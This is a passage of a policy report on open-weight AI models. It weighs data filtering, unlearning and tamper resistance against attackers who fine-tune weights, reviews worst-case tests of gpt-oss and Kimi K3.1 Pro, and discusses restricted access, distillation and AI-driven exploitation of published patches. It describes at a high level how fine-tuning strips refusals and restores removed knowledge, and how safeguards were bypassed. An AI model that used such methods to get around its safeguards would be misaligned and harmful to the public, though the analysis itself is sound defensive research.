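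The filter had two stages. A keyword search first let through every document with fewer than two terms from a list of suspect words. This cleared over 90% of documents with very little computation. A small classifier could then read the rest and keep the harmless ones. Running it took about 0.83% of the computing power used to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keyword search had caught, about 8% of the main training data.

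O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The original set was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tested the models without showing them the choices. On that second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of general ability.

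The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one update of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defences, which developers add to a finished model, had failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering also survived fine-tuning on harmless data, which quickly undid the best earlier defences. A hospital that adapts a filtered model to its patient notes is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

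O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very much in absolute terms. Each run took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost $170 even at $5 an hour for each chip. The team thinks good data would be the greater obstacle, since the questions and documents they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to get. But nobody knows how closely the effort of collecting such data is related to the damage it could do.

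The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text, helped against this, but no tested combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. Filtering also seems to do little about behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as producing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. The models were small, handled only text, and had not been trained to follow instructions, so they were quite different from a frontier model that works as an agent.

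### Making missing knowledge harder to put back

Researchers first tried to build tamper resistance by "unlearning", in which the developer trains a finished model to lose a particular kind of knowledge. The knowledge usually comes back quickly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared unlearning with filtering the training data, either by removing whole documents or by removing only the suspect words within them. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method, and undoing word-by-word removal took 13 times as many.

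That 1.5 advantage for document filtering is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to recover what the developer had removed. Both filtering and unlearning weakened as models grew, but unlearning weakened faster.

In November, Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) tried suppressing one kind of knowledge while the model was still learning everything else. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because even small models learn a measurable amount of it. Ordinary training steps adjust the weights so that the model predicts text better. After every 50 of these, they took one step in the opposite direction, making the model slightly worse at predicting medical documents. They had already filtered a fifth of the training text by its medical content.

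They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives these counts in millions.

| Parameters | Document filtering alone | Word-by-word filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
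| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression multiplied the work by about 20 compared with document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. The researchers used slightly different settings for the largest models. Knowledge of biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep, declined somewhat, but much less than knowledge of medicine.

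The absolute numbers are less encouraging, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion that a model of this size trains on. The figures for filtering alone are also far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of that difference probably comes from the measure, because predicting medical text is easier to relearn than answering expert questions. Glarou and Jaggi did find that their suppressed models still answered medical questions worse than the filtered ones after a much longer attack. It is unknown whether the growth continues in models thousands of times larger.

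Another approach, which would suit tiered access, is to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training and remove that part before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that this can produce two models, one with the dangerous ability for trusted users and one without it. A developer could host the first model and publish the weights of the second.

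### A challenge to the filtering result

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) returned to the models from *Deep Ignorance* and got a much less favourable result. It found that a preparatory step that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers unchanged lets the filtered model relearn almost as fast as the unfiltered one.

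After a short round of fine-tuning, the filtered model got 69.3% of its training questions right and the unfiltered model 68.9%. Without the preparatory step, the filtered model had reached only 58.5%. The researchers also reversed the ranking by making the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, without removing any data. They conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once an attacker takes this into account.

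That conclusion seems too strong for the experiment. On questions the models hadn't trained on, the filtered model reached 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so some effect of filtering may remain, although three runs of each are too few to be sure. The fine-tuning also lasted only 293 steps, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened over the 10,000 steps of the original test.

The paper's theoretical argument is harder to dismiss. Filtering controls what information a model contains at release, but how quickly the model can learn something new depends on other properties of the weights that filtering doesn't constrain. Rosati and colleagues construct a simple model that contains no information about the right answers and still learns them in a single step. So a regulator couldn't treat proof that a model lacks some knowledge as proof that the model would be slow to learn it.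 The developer would have to test how quickly attackers familiar with the latest research could train that knowledge into the model. DETER's result needs the same kind of testing before anyone relies on it.

### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking, then tested the result (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Other developers had mostly reported how often the released version of an open model refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of how the model will behave after a stranger has retrained it.

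They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They also assumed that this attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

Retraining reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving the model's general ability. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused. But it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of four internal biology tests, by one point, and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On outside tests by SecureBio, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model.

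The extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses that the hacking exercises didn't fix, such as managing time badly and giving up too early on promising approaches.

OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological help available from open models but wouldn't substantially advance it, which contributed to its decision to release the model. The result was reassuring mainly because gpt-oss was some way behind the frontier, and it is not evidence that the model's refusals survived fine-tuning.

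### Why filtering helped in one case and not the other

OpenAI also removed hazardous biosecurity material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose developers had not cut the biology data in the same way. gpt-oss was no worse at biology, which suggests that the halving did not work.

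The results probably differ partly because the teams removed different amounts of data. In their strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every document with two or more suspect terms. If a developer halves the data, a fact that appeared in 1,000 documents still appears in about 500, and a large model may need far fewer than that to learn it. The tests also differed. *Deep Ignorance* mostly measured recall of specialist facts, while several of OpenAI's tests asked for troubleshooting and planning, which a strong reasoning model can partly work out from general science.

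The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini is also weak evidence, because they are different models and one might be better at biology for unrelated reasons. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models that differed only in their training data. Research on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, lacks such a comparison. Fine-tuning it on the viral genomes that its developers had left out of its training data improved some dangerous abilities, but, as the protein study notes, nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

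Casper and colleagues think that filtering works best when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, and that how a developer does it matters a lot. They also say that developers' reports often leave out how much data was filtered and how much computing power was used to do it. A regulator therefore learns very little from a statement that a developer "filtered hazardous data", and would learn much more from scores for the same model with and without the filter.

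### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI published such scores in October 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The company had noticed that hacking ability rose steadily as it scaled up the later stages of training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

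Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot measured the effect by testing its models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. A model got the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to take control by running its own code. The scores below are Moonshot's, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

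| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. But the unfiltered version had scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and filtering removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Most of the skill seems to have come from general improvement at programming and long tasks, which Moonshot could hardly leave out of a coding model. Biology may be easier to filter, because a model can be useful to most people without knowing much virology.

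British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in July, before Moonshot released the model's weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as a measure of a model's ability to turn a known flaw into a complete exploit. K3 scored 32%, ahead of the open-weight GLM-5.2 at 24%, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never achieved full control, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20.

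K3.1 Pro was much stronger. On 8 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated company networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). On one small network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5. It also succeeded once on a harder version that Mythos 5 didn't finish. Neither model completed the hardest network. Each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026).

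Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, and the networks had no active defenders. The institute warned that success on these networks doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. Still, anyone can download K3.1 Pro, whereas only approved users can use Mythos 5. K3.1 Pro also refused none of the institute's hacking tasks, so the testers had no safeguard to remove.

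Their results therefore describe the model as delivered. No published test appears to show whether fine-tuning restores the skill that Moonshot filtered out. The unfiltered version's 90.5% roughly indicates what an attacker might recover, but an attacker who trained the model specifically for hacking could exceed it, because Moonshot wasn't trying to maximize that skill. However, training on hacking exercises did little to improve the hacking ability of gpt-oss, which had already been through extensive general training.

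An outside laboratory with enough hardware could now run the experiment on the public weights. The experiment would be more informative if Moonshot also gave an institute such as AISI confidential access to the unfiltered version. The testers could then check the 9.5-point difference on their own networks and measure how much fine-tuning is needed to close it.

### Testing the worst plausible version

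No built-in defence has yet been shown to be reliable enough to justify publishing weights on its own. The evidence suggests that, before release, developers should build the most dangerous version of the model that a plausible attacker could make and compare it with the models attackers can already use. Filtering and tamper-resistant training should count in the model's favour only if they make that modified version measurably less dangerous.

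Applying the rule requires a description of the attacker, because a student with a rented chip and a state laboratory will get very different things out of the same weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague. Zhang proposes that they specify six things before testing: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Otherwise, a developer that wanted a reassuring result could assume a weak attacker. Medical researchers similarly register their analysis before a trial so that they can't choose a convenient one afterwards.

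The comparison also has to treat both models alike. Suppose that Heron, the invented model from earlier, solves 45 of 100 hacking tasks after its developer retrains it, while the best open-weight rival solves 42 as downloaded. Heron seems to add three tasks. But an attacker can retrain the rival too, and if that brings the rival to 50, Heron adds nothing on this test. OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models when it tested gpt-oss, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add. Overstating is the safer error, but a developer that compared its own model as delivered with a retrained rival would make its release look harmless.

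Zhang notes that it is often difficult to establish a shared baseline for what is already available. The judgment on Kimi K3.1 Pro depends heavily on which baseline is used. Moonshot's standard compares a release with the best models of any kind, and the release was acceptable by that standard because two OpenAI models had already beaten the hardest network in the British AISI's tests. It also added nothing over DeepSeek's open-weight model on Moonshot's own exploit test. But no earlier open-weight model had reached its level on AISI's networks, and the public couldn't freely use the closed model it matched.

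The relevant baseline for judging misuse is what attackers can actually get, so a closed model's capabilities count only to the extent that attackers can get past its safeguards. OpenAI allowed for this by comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, as an upper limit on what somebody might extract from the public service. Against this baseline, AISI's result suggests that K3.1 Pro did add to what attackers could do, even though Moonshot had kept its promise.

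Even a careful worst-case test can underestimate a model's dangerous capabilities. Wallace and colleagues list reasons why their test might have done so, including small training datasets and simple tools, and add that further training on the material they had filtered out might have increased those capabilities. Somebody may also discover a better method after the release, as Rosati and colleagues did 14 months after *Deep Ignorance*. A developer should therefore leave a margin below its limit, as Tse and colleagues recommend for open weights in general.

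### How small steps add up

Small marginal risks can add up to a large one, as the earlier example of ten 5% improvements showed. Judging a release only by its marginal risk can also make a developer's own limit meaningless. Heron's developer set a limit of 40 for publishing the weights, and the retrained Heron scores 45. If the rival scores 50 after the same retraining, a developer that looks only at marginal risk will publish Heron anyway.

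OpenAI recognized this problem in its own method. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should also consider absolute risk, because small increases over a series of releases could bring open-weight models to "high or critical levels."

Defenders of the marginal comparison fairly argue that withholding Heron would protect almost nobody while people can download a stronger rival. That holds for any single release, but the rival's developer could have made the same argument by pointing to the model before it, so each release can be used to justify the next.

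Developers could make the accumulation visible by comparing every new release with a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model of January 2026, as well as with the best one today. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro scores 4.7 points below DeepSeek's current model and 47.7 points above Moonshot's previous one. A regulator would want to see both numbers, because the same release looks like a small step back in the first comparison and a very large step forward in the second.

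A developer could also keep an absolute limit that applies whatever rivals have published. This would stop the drift if every developer observed it. If one ignored it, the others would lose users to that developer without making the public much safer, and they would be tempted to treat the limit as obsolete. An absolute limit for open weights therefore needs either agreement among the few developers whose models could reach it, several of them in China, or governments willing to enforce it on all of them.

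They may not have long to agree. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its December results suggest that the gap has stayed broadly the same. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

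## Does restricted access give defenders an advantage?

Open-weight models have been matching the hacking ability of closed ones within months, so restricting a closed model can give defenders a head start but no lasting protection. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) calls this head start an "adaptation buffer", a term borrowed from other researchers. Even when restricting access works, it delays useful products and makes the developer's claims about the model harder to check. How much defenders gain depends on whether the right people get access, how long the restriction lasts, and whether defenders fix their systems before it ends.

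### Who gets in

Suppose 10,000 organisations apply for the vetted tier of Heron, the invented model from earlier, and 100 of them (1%) are fronts for attackers. The other 9,900 are defenders. With stricter checks, the developer usually admits fewer attackers but mistakenly refuses more defenders. All the rates in this table are invented.

| Checks | Share of attackers admitted | Share of defenders refused | Attackers admitted | Defenders refused |
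|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20% | 2% | 20 | 198 |
| Moderate | 5% | 10% | 5 | 990 |
| Strict | 2% | 25% | 2 | 2,475 |

With moderate checks, only about one in 1,800 admitted organisations is an attacker, but the developer also turns away 990 defenders. Moving from light to moderate checks means refusing about 53 more defenders for each extra attacker kept out, and moving from moderate to strict means refusing 495. Whether stricter checks are worthwhile depends on how much damage an attacker could do before the developer noticed and closed the account. Light checks are probably enough for a tool that only suggests patches, while strict ones may be justified for a model that can attack a power grid.

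The table assumes that everybody applies once. Repeated attempts favour the attacker, as they do with harmful fine-tuning jobs. An attacker who makes ten independent applications, each with a 5% chance of approval, has a 40% chance of getting in. A refused defender who has to gather better evidence and reapply loses some of the head start even if the second application succeeds.

The number of approved organisations understates how many people can use the model, because each organisation may give access to many employees and contractors. If 200 approved organisations each gave 50 people access, 10,000 people could use the model, and the developer might know little about most of them.

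The best-documented failure since April was of this kind. Members of a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that the group still had access about two weeks later and hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

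Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, and better screening of applicants would not have prevented this. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 or so companies, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have gained access. That is a guess, but it is reasonable to plan for it, since a state intelligence service has more resources than a Discord group.

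Wrongful refusals are harder to document, because a refused firm has no breach to report and may not want to reveal that it failed a background check. In the clearest case of legitimate defenders losing access, the government's June export directive cut off everyone, including security teams that Anthropic had already approved. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported that more than 100 security specialists, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the administration to lift the directive.

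Their letter called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This was a reason to restore access, since the restriction was keeping little from attackers, but it also casts doubt on how large a head start Mythos had given defenders.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag between closed and open-weight models by finding the first closed model that did as well as the best open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. The result depends on the test and on which closed models they include.

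Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines cybersecurity test results into an index called the Cyber ECI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported that the top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the closed frontier had reached on this index six to seven months earlier. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the lag at only about three months. It used general benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best closed models available to the public.

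The lag may not have halved between October and December, because Raschka measured overall ability, used a newer open model, and left out restricted models such as Mythos, which matter most for a defender's head start. The best open-weight model from an American company, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind on the same scores.

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of test for its July estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers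 the network result weaker evidence because it used few networks, and a model may stall on one because it is bad at long tasks in general, not at hacking in particular. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

In September, Anthropic ran a more demanding comparison that tested whether models could build complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero.

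| Measure | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | The best at the time | 6 to 7 months |
| 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| Exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
| General benchmark scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | The best available to the public | About 3 months |

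An older comparison gives some reason to think that estimates like these are too short. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make a model look better than it is. On the other hand, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

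The head start that restricted access gave the organisations in Project Glasswing depended on how soon attackers could download a model comparable to the one Anthropic was restricting. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months later. In June, Anthropic had expected many rivals to catch up within a year, but one company's release was enough to end much of the head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that such models "have now arrived" and that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64% of simulated tests.

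Open models are also cheaper to run. In July, a full attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who waits for an open model may be able to afford many more attempts.

### Whether distillation shortens the lag

A developer can catch up faster through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Those answers give the model worked examples to imitate. Without them, it has to discover good solutions largely by trial and error, and most trials fail. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

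In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of collecting more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a letter seen by Reuters. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

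The June figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is no more than a busy programmer might send. A provider would struggle to spot such accounts individually and would need to notice that thousands of them were behaving alike. The law offers limited help because, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune, American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

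The fraudulent accounts were presumably using Claude's ordinary public models, since only about 50 partners had Mythos Preview at the time. Restricting a model therefore also makes it harder to distil. But Anthropic told senators that distillation helps China reach Mythos Preview's capabilities. This is plausible because much of a model's hacking skill seems to come from general skill at programming and long tasks, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers can distil both of those skills from a public model.

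People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), an American official said that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three are anonymous. Anthropic, which made the most detailed allegations, sells the models in question and wants the government's protection.

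Measurements of the lag don't show whether distillation shortens it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about three months behind on its general index in October 2025. Epoch AI later found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, so the general lag did not shrink while Anthropic was alleging distillation on an industrial scale. AISI estimates that the lag in hacking did shrink between 2025 and July 2026. Without distillation, both lags might have been longer. A developer could find out by training the same model with and without answers taken from another model, but the companies that could run this experiment have little reason to publish the results.

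### What Glasswing found and how much was fixed

In about six weeks, Project Glasswing's partners and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

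Mozilla's result is the better sign that defenders benefit, because the flaws have been fixed. The partners mostly maintain their own software and employ people to fix it. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and fixes for those projects came much more slowly. The May figures come from Openwall (2026), which quoted Anthropic's public dashboard, and the later figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

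| Open-source flaws of any severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled between the two dates, even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Maintainers fixed an average of about 23 flaws a week, while about 149 more were reported each week. At that rate of patching, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

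The reports also cover only some of what the models have found. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real, so false alarms are not the main cause of the delay. Anthropic says human review limits the pace of reporting. Maintainers are under strain too, and some asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to write patches. In May, a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only the 75 flaws already patched, out of 530 reported.

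Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called it strange that so few flaws had been fixed, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". In May, the number was low partly because many reports were only weeks old. That explanation was weaker by November, since the usual 90 days had passed for every flaw reported by May.

The dashboard undercounts fixes because maintainers don't always announce them. Its earlier totals for reports may have been slightly too high, since the number fell slightly in the November update after Anthropic removed duplicates. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, noticed several cases in Anthropic's records in which a patch appeared before Anthropic had reported the flaw. In one case involving OpenSSL, another company had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report, which suggests that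 some of the flaws could be found without Mythos.

Defenders also benefit from models that aren't restricted. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its code scanner, Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. They were much faster than open-source maintainers, which Anthropic attributes in large part to customers repairing their own code. The comparison suggests that who owns the code, and who is paid to repair it, may matter more than having the best model.

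### When a fix helps the attacker

A patch protects users only once they install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an open-weight model could exploit this gap. They gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and up to 48 hours to work on each version of Firefox.

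GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by opening a malicious web page. The researchers had spent over $100,000 developing and testing the setup, so a novice couldn't have repeated this for $1,000. Similar spending on Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on another, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

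Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues think that may still be too slow, and suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they can ship them. Large companies can do this more easily than open-source projects, whose code and changes are normally public. Glasswing's many patches also carry a risk, because each published fix may help an attacker with an open-weight model break into systems whose owners are slow to update.

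### Organisations without the staff

A hospital that receives access to a strong model still needs staff to run it, judge what it finds, and change systems that doctors are using. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that defenders given only access would therefore waste much of their head start. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities often run old systems, spend too little on security, and compete for specialists with banks that can pay more. Many of them were fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap automated attacks could remove that protection.

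Even installing somebody else's fix takes work. An administrator has to check that it doesn't break anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports. A water company may also have to wait until it can safely take equipment out of service.

Better products can take over some of this work. Claude Security suggests fixes, but a person still has to approve each one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. Code scanning helps only organisations that have their own code. A hospital mostly runs other companies' software, so its suppliers have to write the patches.

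Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to run something like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Officials would first decide which defenders need help most, starting with services such as energy and water and with software that many sectors share. They would then pay for tools that fit how these organisations work. An American programme is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals, including full-scale digital copies of hospital systems to test it on. Finally, engineers would install the tools on site, because many organisations could not do so alone.

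Small organisations still benefit from restricted access whenever a supplier fixes a flaw and the fix reaches them. But money for staff may now protect more of them than another round of access approvals would. The developers' contributions are small relative to the problem. Anthropic's $35 million in credits can help a volunteer write a patch but can't pay for the volunteer's time, and SecurityWeek puts Anthropic's earlier direct donations at $4 million.

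### How much time is left

The time a defender has left is roughly the open-weight lag (the delay before attackers can download a comparable model) minus the time needed to get access, find and fix vulnerabilities, and install the patches. If the result is positive, the defender finishes before attackers can download such a model, and if it is negative, the defender is exposed for that number of weeks.

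The illustration below uses three invented defenders and lags of 28 weeks (Epoch AI's estimate for hacking), 17 weeks (the lower end of AISI's estimate) and 13 weeks (Raschka's overall figure). The browser maker gets access on the first day and needs six weeks to fix its flaws and update its users. The supplier of hospital software gets access after eight weeks, the time between Glasswing's launch and its June expansion, and takes 13 weeks to prepare its patches, about as long as the usual 90-day disclosure window. The hospital has no access, so it waits for the supplier's patches and then needs another ten weeks to test and install them.

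| Defender | Wait for access | Time to fix and install | Left of a 28-week lag | Left of a 17-week lag | Left of a 13-week lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker | 0 weeks | 6 weeks | 22 | 11 | 7 |
| Software supplier | 8 weeks | 13 weeks | 7 | −4 | −8 |
| Hospital | 8 weeks, through its supplier | 23 weeks | −3 | −14 | −18 |

The browser maker finishes in time under every estimate of the lag. The supplier finishes late if the lag is shorter than 21 weeks, a threshold within the range of current estimates. The hospital is late even under the longest estimate, and an open-source project that hasn't yet fixed a flaw reported in May is later than the hospital.

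A restriction can reduce defenders' exposure even when the remainder is negative. If the developer had released the model to everybody at once, attackers and defenders would have started together, and the supplier would have been exposed for the full 13 weeks that its patches take. With a 17-week lag and an eight-week wait for access, it is exposed for four weeks. The nine-week gain is the lag minus the wait. The hospital gains the same nine weeks, so it is exposed for 14 weeks instead of 23.

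The gain disappears if the defender waits as long for access as the attacker waits for an open model. Unauthorised access can make matters worse than an open release would. Suppose an attacker gets into the restricted model on the first day, as the Discord group reportedly did with Mythos Preview. The supplier starts in week 8 and finishes in week 21, so it is exposed to that attacker for 21 weeks, compared with 13 under an open release. Slow admission therefore weakens security, and a developer should add a month of checks only if it expects them to keep out enough attackers to make up for the delay.

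The calculation is greatly simplified. It treats fixing all of a defender's flaws as one job, but a sensible defender fixes the worst first and may be fairly safe long before the last patch. It also assumes that attackers strike as soon as they have the model, when they still need a reason to attack and a flaw the defender has missed. States with strong models of their own may not need to wait for an open one. But a developer or government can do little to lengthen the lag once other laboratories are close behind, and saving a week on admission or patching helps the defender as much as adding a week to the lag.

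## Can outsiders check what developers report?

Developers use test results to decide who gets a capability, and governments use them to decide whether a release should wait. Most people can't reproduce those results. Customers of a closed model can't get the safeguard-free version that the developer tested, and the US government's benchmark for covered models is classified. Open weights help only partly, because anyone with enough hardware can test Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only Moonshot can rerun its exploit test on the unfiltered version.

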